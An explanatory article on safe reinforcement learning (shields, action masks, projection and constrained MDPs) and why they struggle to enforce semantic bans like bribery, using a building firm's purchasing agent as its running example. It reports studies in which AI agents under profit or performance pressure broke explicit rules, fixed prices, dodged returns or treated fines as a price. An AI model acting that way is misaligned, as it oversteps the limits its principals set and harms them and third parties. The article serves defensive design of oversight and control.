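# Shielding, action masking and constrained MDPs for prohibitions on bribery, coercion and bad intent

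## A purchasing agent and the payments it must not make

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. Its tools include shields, which sit outside the trained system and allow only actions after which a stated safety rule can still hold; action masks, which remove disallowed actions before the agent chooses; projection, which replaces a disallowed action with the nearest allowed one; and constrained Markov decision processes, which keep the expected total of an unwanted quantity within a set limit.

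All of these tools require someone to specify which states or actions are forbidden. That is often easy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a water tank that should never fall below one litre and a car that should never jump a red light, and a sensor can detect either violation. It is much harder when the ban is on bribery, coercion or acting with bad intent, because there may be nothing to measure.

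The difficulty is now practical because agents spend money. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that business customers of Amazon's software marketplace can give an agent a budget and decide which purchases need a person's approval.

Suppose a small building firm has handed its purchasing to an agent that can send messages, sign contracts and make payments. Over a few months, the agent pays the same consultant $5,000 four times.

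- One payment buys a soil survey.
- One buys a building permit. The consultant is the permit officer's brother, and the officer approves the application in return for the money.
- One is a thank-you. An official passed one of the firm's sites some weeks earlier, on the merits and with no talk of money, and the consultant hands the $5,000 on to her.
- One answers a threat. The consultant has told the firm that its machinery will be wrecked if it doesn't pay.

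The firm's payment log has fields for payee, amount, currency, spending category and invoice text. The four entries match in every field, including the invoice text, "consultancy, site works".

The survey is ordinary business and the permit payment is a bribe. The thank-you is harder to classify, since legal definitions of a bribe differ on whether to include gifts that nobody agreed to in advance. In the last case the firm is the victim, though its own rules might still forbid the payment.

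### States, policies and predicates

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the money left in the account, the open contracts, the permits granted and the messages waiting. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as sending a message or making a payment. The state then changes, partly by chance (the permit office may answer this week or next month), and the agent receives a *reward*, a number its designers have chosen. The building firm might award points for each finished stage of work and deduct some for money spent.

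A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these pieces. Alshiekh and colleagues write it as a tuple (S, s_I, A, P, R). S is the set of states, s_I is the starting state and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and R gives the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

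The agent's *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the building firm rewards finished stages, and the reward doesn't depend on how the firm got its permits. Then paying $5,000 to get a permit two months sooner is a good purchase by this measure, and training will push the policy towards it.

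An agent built on a language model may never have had reinforcement learning on purchasing. The vocabulary still applies, because the agent's policy is whatever turns what it reads into its next message or payment.

A *history* is the sequence of states and actions so far, and a *predicate* is a test that returns true or false for a state, an action or a history. Many useful predicates need the history. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out that reading a database and sending an email outside the company are each harmless, but doing one after the other may leak data. They model a rule as a function that returns the probability of a violation, given the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action, and facts that the organisation keeps about all its agents. A predicate is the special case in which this probability is always 0 or 1.

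What such a function can read matters a good deal in what follows, so it needs a name of its own. The *record* is everything the enforcement mechanism can read when it decides: past states and actions, messages, and the action now proposed. The record is usually smaller than the history of the world. If the two brothers settled the permit over dinner, their agreement is part of what happened and is nowhere in the record. (Formally, an agent or a mechanism that sees only part of the state is in a *partially observable* MDP.)

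### Staying within the budget, and never bribing

"Never spend more than the budget" is easy to write as a predicate. Let spent(h) be the total of all payments in the history h, amount(a) the size of the proposed payment a, and B the budget. The payment is allowed exactly when

spent(h) + amount(a) ≤ B.

With a budget of $18,000, the firm's agent can pay the consultant three times. A fourth payment would bring the total to $20,000, so the predicate returns false whatever that payment is for. If the soil survey comes last, the firm can't buy it.

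Even this rule needs a decision about what counts as spending. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that buy access to online services. The system computes the daily total from completed payments, so a request alone doesn't use up the allowance. Once the designers have settled what counts, the system can enforce the limit by simple arithmetic. In the paper's experiments, the limits cut total spending by 27.3%. The system blocked requests that exceeded the budget, so only 52.8% of requests succeeded.

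Most controls that companies can buy for their agents are of this kind. The payments firm Sunrate offers a virtual card for agents, which a business can restrict by merchant category, amount, currency, geography and validity period, according to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* describes similar cards with spending limits and merchant restrictions. A close research parallel to the building firm is the simulated buyer in *SARC* (2026), which places 1,000 orders per run and is rewarded for total spend, a deliberately wrong goal. The buyer is subject to three rules that a program can check against stored fields: orders above €50,000 need approval, spending of €475,000 or more within 24 hours should trigger a slowdown, and first-time suppliers need a review.

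"Never bribe" is different because it can't be checked from the payment log alone. Let f be any predicate that reads only the log entry. The four entries are identical, so f must return the same answer for all four. Either it blocks them all and the firm goes without its soil survey, or it allows them all and the firm pays the officer's brother for its permit. This is true however f is written, even if it is trained on a million past payments.

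Letting the mechanism read more than the log often works. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) contains pairs of office tasks in which the same kind of request is permitted in one world and forbidden in the other. In one pair, a supervisor asks for approval of a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, and a notice lowers it to 50,000, but the notice has taken effect in only one of the two worlds. In 115 of the 155 pairs where the deciding fact has to be looked up, the user's messages are identical in both worlds. The request alone doesn't show whether the payment is permitted, but a mechanism that can find the notice and read its date will get both cases right.

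For the building firm, a wider record might include the message in which the consultant promised the permit, or the survey report that arrived a week after the payment, but it may include neither. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem, in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service can each produce an accurate record, but nothing links the charge to the task the user set. The instruction in that case at least exists in writing, whereas people who arrange bribes have good reason to write nothing down.

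Even with a transcript of everything the consultant, the officer and the firm ever said to one another, someone would still have to decide whether "my brother always looks after people who look after us" was an offer, and whether the firm accepted it by paying. Facts may be missing from the record and, separately, the rule may require an interpretation that nobody has reduced to a test on recorded facts.

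Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, separate these gaps with a test of which rules a machine can enforce as an agent acts. They ask whether the mechanism can observe the event in time, whether the rule is precise enough to automate, whether intervention can come early enough to help, and whether logs would later show what happened. Their worked example is also a purchasing agent. A list of approved vendors and a spending threshold pass the test, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly is left to human judgment because people dispute what fairness requires. A ban on bribery can fail on two counts, since the mechanism may not observe the bribe in time and the rule may be too imprecise to automate.

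A *semantic prohibition* is a ban of this second sort, one whose application depends on intent, agreement or social meaning. "Do not bribe" and "do not coerce" are semantic prohibitions, unlike "stay within $18,000". The line isn't perfectly sharp, as we saw with the question of what counts as spending. But a firm can define "spend" once, in advance, and leave the rest to a computer, whereas whether a payment is a bribe has to be judged for each payment.

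Researchers who test agents face the same division when they score the results. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, could score breaches of trading limits and minimum wages by comparing a number with a threshold, but they used a language model to score misleading omissions and euphemisms.

### Why put the check outside the policy

A purchasing agent that has only been trained or told not to bribe may still have learned the wrong policy, and its owner may not find out until the agent has paid a bribe.

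An agent with a target can break rules without being told to. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 AI models each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year with the aim of maximising profit. The researchers neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it. Agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and some agreed with competitors to fix prices.

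Ling and colleagues gave agents explicit limits and varied the source of the pressure to break them. When the agents had only a performance target, and neither the user nor anyone else in the scenario wanted a breach, between 10.1% and 29.5% of their actions still broke a rule, depending on the model. One rule capped how much of a risky asset a portfolio agent could hold. None of the eight models broke this cap when the user asked outright for a breach, but two broke it in more than 90% of their actions when they simply had a return to achieve. The building firm's agent might likewise refuse the request "bribe the permit officer" and still pay the brother when its task is to have the permit by Friday.

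Writing the rule into the agent's instructions helps, but unevenly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models each act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The instructions contained a regulation on purchases above $1,000, which in its strictest wording required suppliers with a certain environmental certificate. Certified suppliers cost $5,200 or more, and the others $3,100 or less. With this wording and no other pressure, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but compliance fell to 48% for one model and 34% for another, as if the fine were a price for breaking the rule. Across the experiment's conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

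Ten of those twelve were open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself. Zhao and Lin's tests, on different tasks, included leading commercial models. The two safest, both from OpenAI, avoided the forbidden act in 99.1% of the runs where there was one to avoid, and the weakest model did so in 62.7%. In a follow-up with six models, agents took a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the files showed that they lacked permission, and in 10.3% when the deciding evidence was absent. Four privacy tasks produced most of that difference, so it may not carry over to payments in general, though a firm whose consultant made his deal over dinner would also lack the deciding evidence.

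In the toner experiment, a few lines of code that looked up the chosen supplier's certificate would have stopped every violation, whichever model the company had picked and whatever the manager had said to it. This independence from the model is the main attraction of a check outside the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm may be too complex to analyse, but the safety rule and the component that enforces it can remain manageable, so a shield's guarantee holds largely regardless of how the agent learned.

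An outside check can also be inspected. Kaptein and colleagues insist that the function be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision. They contrast this with safeguards inside the agent's own program, which nobody can audit or update separately, and which an agent able to write code might get around. They concede that an outside check is no better if the agent can find a path that avoids it. The Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout raises a related concern in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), advising companies that get both their agents and the controls from one provider to find ways of testing those controls themselves.

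None of this helps, though, unless the data records what the check needs to test. The toner rule worked because the supplier list had a column for the certificate. The building firm's log has no column for "bribe", and if the firm added one, a person or program would still have to decide which payments were bribes.

Two questions remain. What must shields, masks, projection and constrained MDPs be given for their guarantees to apply? And when the ban is on bribery, coercion or bad intent, could that input come from a formal rule, a trained classifier, a language model that judges each payment, or a person?

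## Shields, action masks and projection

To keep the building firm within its $18,000, a program has to recognise overspending and act before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield therefore needs both the rule and a model of how the environment may respond to the agent. An algorithm uses these to work out in advance which actions could leave the agent unable to prevent a violation, and the shield blocks those actions.

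### Building a shield by hand

Suppose the firm's agent buys only from the consultant, at $5,000 a contract. The agent can ask the manager for approval, sign a contract, or wait. Once the agent has signed, the consultant collects the money by direct debit whenever he likes, and the agent can't cancel. The manager's approval, if it comes, covers all the month's contracts. The firm's two rules are that payments must never total more than $18,000 and that no money may go out before the manager has approved.

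Alshiekh and colleagues start by writing such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. To the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) it adds operators such as G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The firm's rules become

G(spent ≤ 18,000) ∧ ((¬pay U approved) ∨ G ¬pay).

The second part means that either no payment happens until the approval comes, or no payment ever happens. Both alternatives are necessary because "until" in this logic implies that the approval eventually comes.

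Both rules are *safety properties*, which shields of this kind are built for. Any violation of a safety property can be detected from a finite stretch of a single history. For example, once a debit takes the total to $20,000, the firm has broken its budget, and no later event can change that.

A standard algorithm then turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the history one event at a time and stores only the information needed to check the rule. For the firm, this information is whether the approval has come and how many payments have gone out. The automaton has five acceptable states: no approval and no payments, or approval with zero, one, two or three payments. A payment before approval, or a fourth payment, sends it to an error state that it never leaves.

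The model of the environment can be coarse. It doesn't need probabilities or details that have no bearing on the rule, such as the weather or the price of timber. It may include events that never happen in practice, but it must include every relevant event that can happen. In the firm's model, after each action by the agent, either the manager approves, the consultant collects on one signed contract, or nothing happens.

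The algorithm combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent wins if the game never reaches the error state. The algorithm assumes that the environment always makes the worst possible move for the agent, even though the consultant is presumably not trying to make the firm exceed its budget.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), describes how the algorithm solves the game by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state from which the environment can move into that set whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add.

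For the firm, the first pass adds every state in which the agent has signed a contract without approval, because the consultant may collect at once, and every state in which the firm has paid $15,000 and has another contract outstanding. The second pass adds the states with $10,000 paid and two contracts outstanding, because one debit leads to a state already in the set. The third adds those with $5,000 paid and three outstanding, and the fourth adds those with nothing paid and four outstanding, after which the process stops.

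The states that remain form the *winning region*, from which the agent can keep to the rules whatever the environment does. Some examples:

| Paid | Signed, not yet collected | Approval | Status | May the agent sign another contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | no | safe | no |
| $0 | $5,000 | no | lost | – |
| $10,000 | $0 | yes | safe | yes |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | yes | safe | no |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | yes | lost | – |
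| $20,000 | $0 | yes | violation | – |

In the fifth row, the firm has paid $8,000 less than its limit and has broken no rule. But the consultant can collect on both contracts, and the agent cannot stop him. A check of completed payments alone would have let the agent sign both.

The shield allows an action if every response in the model leaves the game inside the winning region. Asking and waiting always pass this test from a safe state. Signing passes only if the approval has come and

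paid + signed + 5,000 ≤ 18,000.

The firm said only that payments mustn't exceed the budget. The calculation shows that money has to count against the budget from the moment the agent signs for it.

Alshiekh and colleagues get a similar result for their water tank, which holds 100 litres. Once opened, the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in. Their shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 the tank could reach 100 before the valve is allowed to close.

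The tank's game has 602 states, and the running time of the backward calculation grows only in proportion to the size of the game. But the number of states grows quickly. Ten suppliers, each with its own approval and up to three outstanding contracts, give 8^10 combinations, or more than a billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Designers can often shrink the problem by leaving out detail. For example, if one approval covers every supplier, they need to track only the total outstanding for the firm's budget rule, however many suppliers there are.

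### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Before the manager approves anything, the purchasing agent's list would be "ask, wait". A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and substitutes another action only if the choice is unsafe. The firm could put a post-posed shield around an agent it bought ready-made, since the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions. If it submits "sign, ask, wait" before approval, the shield skips "sign" and the agent asks.

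In both positions the shield should restrict the agent as little as possible, which Alshiekh and colleagues call *minimum interference*. They prove that their shields block an action only when necessary by constructing, for every blocked action, an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action risks a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, note that a safety rule has a single most permissive controller, if it has any, so that controller determines which actions a minimally intervening shield should allow.

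"Minimum" is relative to the model, though. If the consultant always waits for the manager's approval before he collects, an early signature does no harm, but the shield still blocks it because the model allows for an early debit. The firm could add his habit to the model and get a more permissive shield, but the guarantee would then depend on his keeping the habit.

The winning region is also specific to one set of rules. If the manager cuts the budget to $12,000 after the firm has paid $10,000 and signed for another $5,000, the agent ends up in a lost state that it did nothing to cause. Corsi and colleagues study changing rules in robots that discover obstacles as they move. They compute a shield for each possible rule beforehand. When several rules apply together, they keep only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then remove dead ends.

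That last step is needed because two shields can conflict. Suppose the firm must also pay wages by Friday and the budget won't cover them. On Friday the budget shield allows only waiting and the wage shield allows only paying, so no action satisfies both. The algorithm has to delete that state, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into it, and so on backwards. In the robot experiments this took at most a few seconds per step, and recomputing the whole shield took up to five times as long.

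### Action masks

An action mask applies a list of allowed actions inside the policy itself. Many policies are neural networks that give each action a score, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(aᵢ) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ).

The mask replaces the score of every disallowed action with minus infinity, or in practice with a large negative number such as −100,000,000. The exponential of that number is almost zero, so the agent never picks the action, and the probabilities of the allowed actions rise to sum to one.

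Designers used masks for years without showing that learning still worked with them. Policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, estimate how a small change in each score would affect the expected return, and adjust the scores accordingly. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) showed that this estimate is still correct when a mask overwrites scores.

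Their worked example has four actions with equal scores, so each has probability 0.25. The agent picks the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient for the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If a mask rules out the third action, the other three have probability 0.33 each. The gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the third score gets no update.

In any state, the mask either leaves each action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is differentiable and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. But the update has to use the masked probabilities. When Huang and Ontañón sampled actions from the masked policy but computed updates from the unmasked one, the policy changed far more from one update to the next.

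One experiment tested action masks in a simplified strategy game where the agent earns points by harvesting resources. On the largest map, a unit picked at random was a valid choice only 0.34% of the time. Agents with masks averaged 40 points on all four map sizes. Agents without masks were, in most versions, penalized for each invalid action. With the best-chosen penalty, they also reached 40 on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 on the larger maps.

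Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why penalties can do so badly. If we train the purchasing agent without a mask and penalise it for signing before approval, nearly every early attempt to sign lowers the score for signing, because the agent rarely has approval at that stage. The network uses the same parameters in all states, so the score also falls in states where the manager has approved, including ones the agent has never reached. By the time the agent reaches those states, it has almost stopped trying to sign.

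For policies whose scores are linear in a set of shared features, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of such an action in an unvisited state is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with each training step as long as the action looks worse than the alternatives and the visited and unvisited states have similar features. They saw the same effect in deep networks. In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, the probability that an agent standing on a staircase would descend it fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames without a mask. With a mask, it stayed roughly between 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents eventually recovered, and the strongest type finished with a score of 43.9, against 45.6 with masks, so much of the harm was wasted training.

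An agent trained with a mask may never learn the rule. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks after training, the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents coped better without masks, averaging about 34 points on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. Shields can have the same effect. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of their experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies that had never had one, even when they had been penalised for each blocked action. A firm that trains its purchasing agent with a mask or shield therefore can't remove it just because the agent has behaved well.

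Masks also need a list of separate actions. The firm can mask the "sign contract" button, but a message to the permit officer is harder to mask because the agent can write any text. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) with a softmax, and software can mask particular tokens, but people can offer a bribe in ordinary words.

### Projection

Where actions are quantities, such as a steering angle or an amount of money, the enforcement mechanism can correct a disallowed action by moving it as little as possible. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let φ(s, â) be a predicate that equals 1 if action â is verifiably safe in state s. When the agent proposes a, the mechanism finds the â that

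minimises dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1.

Say the firm has $10,000 left and the agent wants to order $8,000 of cement and $6,000 of timber. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest order within the budget takes $2,000 off each, leaving $6,000 of cement and $4,000 of timber. In general, if the limit is a single linear inequality g·â ≤ c, the solution is

â = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·a − c) / (g·g)).

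Here g is (1, 1), c is 10,000 and the Lagrange multiplier λ is 2,000. λ is zero when the proposed action is already allowed and grows with the size of the correction. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) describes a "safety layer" that corrects a policy's actions, and uses the largest multiplier to show how strongly the layer is intervening. In one task, the agent steers a spaceship along a corridor. The layer often steers it away from the walls at first, but less often as the agent learns the manoeuvres.

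Robots and vehicles usually need a φ that looks ahead, for the same reason the purchasing agent does. One common method accepts a correction only if further actions can then bring the system to a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely.

Suppose the agent proposes to pay $5,000 to the permit officer's brother and the predicate correctly rejects the payment. Projection must then find the nearest allowed payment. If distance means the difference in dollars, the mechanism might try $4,999, which is still a bribe. If it keeps the amount and changes the payee, it needs a way to measure whether the officer's cousin is closer to the brother than the soil surveyor is. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a suitable distance may not exist for discrete actions, such as choosing a payee.

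Projection works worse on messages. If distance is measured by spelling, the nearest allowed message to "pay us or we'll wreck your machinery" might be "pay us or we'll check your machinery". If it is measured by meaning, the nearest would be whatever message keeps as much of the threat as the predicate allows, perhaps a politer version. Projection always picks the allowed action closest to the forbidden one, so when the predicate makes mistakes, that action may well be one it should have forbidden too.

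It makes more sense to replace a rejected payment or message with a fixed fallback, such as holding the payment and telling the manager. Krasowski and colleagues treat replacement as a separate method. The substitute can be a random safe action or a failsafe one, and it needn't resemble the original.

Their survey covers 47 studies of replacement, projection and masking, and they also compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each. None of the methods allowed any violations, whereas the unprotected agents still broke the rules after their training converged. Replacement earned the highest reward on average, and penalising the agent for each correction helped further. Both tasks come from physical control, with a reliable model of the dynamics and a safety condition that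 can be checked geometrically, so the ranking may not carry over to purchasing. The absence of violations follows from a proof and would hold for any task that met the same conditions.

### Shields that allow some risk

The shield in the worked example forbids any action that could end in a violation, however unlikely. That can be too strict. If the consultant hardly ever collects before the manager answers, the firm may be willing to let the agent sign first. *Probabilistic shields* instead limit the probability of a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced the use of probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to break a rule, to supply these probabilities during learning.

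The designers choose a threshold ε and a number of steps h. Let x_h(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from s, provided the agent acts as safely as it can. It equals 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise x_0(s) is 0, and for larger h

x_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P gives their probabilities. The shield allows an action if the sum for that action is at most ε. If there is a 2% chance that the consultant collects before the approval arrives, and no other risk, a shield with ε = 0.05 lets the agent sign and one with ε = 0.01 doesn't.

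The number of steps has to be finite because an event with even a small chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen if the agent runs forever. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) tried several thresholds on a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind, looking 20 steps ahead. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Drones with a threshold of 3% or 5% learned faster and earned more reward than drones allowed no risk, and they also earned more than drones with no shield.

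A shield that applies a risk threshold to each action can still let the total risk of a run exceed that threshold. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which has a 10% chance of disaster. The designers want the total risk to be at most 10%. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. After each step without a disaster, the shield allows B again for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time therefore has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of disaster.

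The shield could keep count of earlier risks, but Könighofer and colleagues say that such methods tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court and colleagues, 2025) adds information to the state and obtains a strict guarantee for both training and use, as long as the safety-relevant probabilities are known. Constrained MDPs instead limit the *expected* total of a cost over a whole run.

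A fixed risk threshold can block every action. The Snake shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by using a relative threshold. It allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action available, where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield therefore always allows at least one action, even if the safest has a 40% chance of breaking the rule. A firm that bans bribery presumably doesn't want the agent to make a payment just because the other payments are more likely to be bribes.

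### When the guarantee holds

For a shield that allows no risk, the guarantee can be stated exactly. It holds if:

- every state that the rule forbids carries the label "unsafe";
- the model includes everything the environment can really do;
- the agent starts in the winning region, and in every state of that region it has at least one action after which all possible responses stay inside the region.

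Under these conditions, no policy can bring the agent to a forbidden state while the shield is active and every action has to pass through it. The proof is by induction. If the agent is in the winning region, it has a safe action, and the shield lets only safe actions through. The model includes the environment's real response, so the next state is also in the winning region. No state in that region is labelled "unsafe", so none is forbidden. Masks and projection give the same guarantee if their allowed actions come from the same calculation.

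A purchasing agent can usually wait, so it is easy to overlook the requirement that a safe action always exists. The requirement can fail when the consultant threatens to wreck the firm's machinery. Suppose one rule forbids paying in response to threats, another forbids letting the machinery come to harm, and the agent cannot protect the machines. Once the consultant makes the threat, paying breaks the first rule, and refusing lets the consultant wreck the machinery, which breaks the second. If somebody in the model can make such a threat at any time, the environment can force a violation from every state, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

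Könighofer and colleagues (2025) say the practical answer in such cases is to weaken the requirements. Krasowski and colleagues describe how designers of self-driving cars do this by not counting unavoidable violations that other road users cause. The firm could likewise forbid its agent to damage machinery and leave the consultant's conduct out of the rule. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to verify that a shield can produce a safe action in every state, even when the rules depend on what happened earlier.

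The model can also fail in more ordinary ways. In the worked example, each contract costs $5,000. If the contract terms let the consultant add 25% for overruns, three contracts can cost $18,750, and the shield would have approved all of them. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent automatically wins the game as soon as the environment does something outside the model, and the shield no longer enforces the rule after that. Some systems therefore add a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted.

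The first difficulty in shielding against bribery is labelling it. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that its vision system has recognised an obstacle. Most of this theory assumes that the shield has access to the full state. Methods for partly hidden states allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the shield's observations. If such a shield had only the firm's payment log, it would have to block the soil survey along with the bribe. An ordinary shield would need someone to label the four $5,000 payments first, and would then enforce those labels perfectly even if they were wrong.

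## Constrained Markov decision processes

A shield checks each action as the agent runs, whereas a constrained MDP builds the prohibition into training by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) develops the theory for engineering problems in which one controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimises one subject to limits on the others.

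Let c(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] for its expected total cost. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose the building firm's agent obtains one permit per *episode*, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Honest dealing earns 10 and costs 0. Bribing the officer earns 30, because the permit comes sooner, and costs 1. The firm sets d at 0.01. If the policy bribes with probability p, then

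J_R = 10 + 20p and J_C = p.

The reward rises with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget. It bribes in 1% of episodes and earns 10.2 on average. Over 10,000 permits, that is about 100 bribes, all within the constraint. If chance produced 120 bribes, the policy would still comply, because the constraint applies only to the expected cost.

Optimal policies for constrained MDPs often have to randomise like this. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on long-run average costs, an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. The firm has one limit, and its agent randomises only in the state where it decides whether to bribe.

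### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price. It subtracts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the budget:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For the permits, this comes to 10 + 0.01λ + (20 − λ)p. The best policy always bribes if λ is below 20, because a bribe then adds more reward than the penalty removes, and never bribes if λ is above 20. The correct multiplier minimizes the agent's best achievable score. That score is 15.15 at λ = 15, 10.25 at λ = 25, and 10.2 at λ = 20, which is also the most the agent can earn within the budget. So the multiplier is 20, the extra reward from a bribe. It is also the rate at which reward rises as the budget loosens, so raising d by 0.01 would earn the firm another 0.2 per permit.

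Designers rarely know the right multiplier in advance, so most algorithms adjust it during training. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes, measure its average cost, and set

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. They then improve the policy, using reward minus λ times cost as its new reward, and repeat.

Suppose λ starts at 15 and η is 1. With this penalty the best policy always bribes, so J_C is 1 and the update raises λ by 0.99, to 15.99. After five more updates λ is 20.94 and the agent stops bribing. J_C is then 0, and λ falls by only 0.01 per update. About 95 updates later λ drops below 20, the agent bribes in every episode of the next batch, and λ rises by 0.99 again. Averaged over many updates, the agent bribes 1% of the time, although each policy along the way bribes either always or never.

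A neural network changes more gradually, but it can swing in a similar way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it reacts late to policy changes, overshoots, and oscillates.

### Constrained policy optimisation

The CPO algorithm, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), computes the multiplier from scratch at every update. It is designed to keep every policy within the budget during training, not only the last one.

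An update starts with a batch of episodes from the current policy. From these the algorithm estimates g, which measures how the reward changes with each of the policy's parameters; b, which does the same for the cost; and the current excess, e = J_C − d. It then looks for the change x in the parameters that

maximises g·x subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The condition with δ keeps the new policy close to the old one. It approximates a limit on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. H is the matrix of that divergence's second derivatives. CPO needs this limit because its estimates come from the old policy's episodes and become unreliable as the new policy moves further from the old one.

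In the permit example, let p be the policy's only parameter. Then g is 20, b is 1 and H is 1/(p(1 − p)). Suppose δ is 0.01 and the agent currently bribes in 0.4% of episodes. The closeness limit would let p rise by about 0.009, but the budget allows only 0.006. CPO therefore raises p by 0.006, and the agent now bribes in exactly 1% of episodes.

If the agent starts with a bribery rate of 5%, the rate has to fall by 0.04, but the closeness limit allows a fall of only about 0.031. No x meets both conditions, so CPO ignores the reward and lowers the bribery rate as far as the limit allows, to about 1.9%. The next update reaches 1%. With a real network these calculations are approximate, so the algorithm also checks each proposed step against the sampled episodes and shortens it if necessary.

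Achiam and colleagues prove that the exact version of this update, starting from a policy within the budget, gives a new policy with

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any one state, from choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it permits an excess of about 14, and the firm's budget is 0.01.

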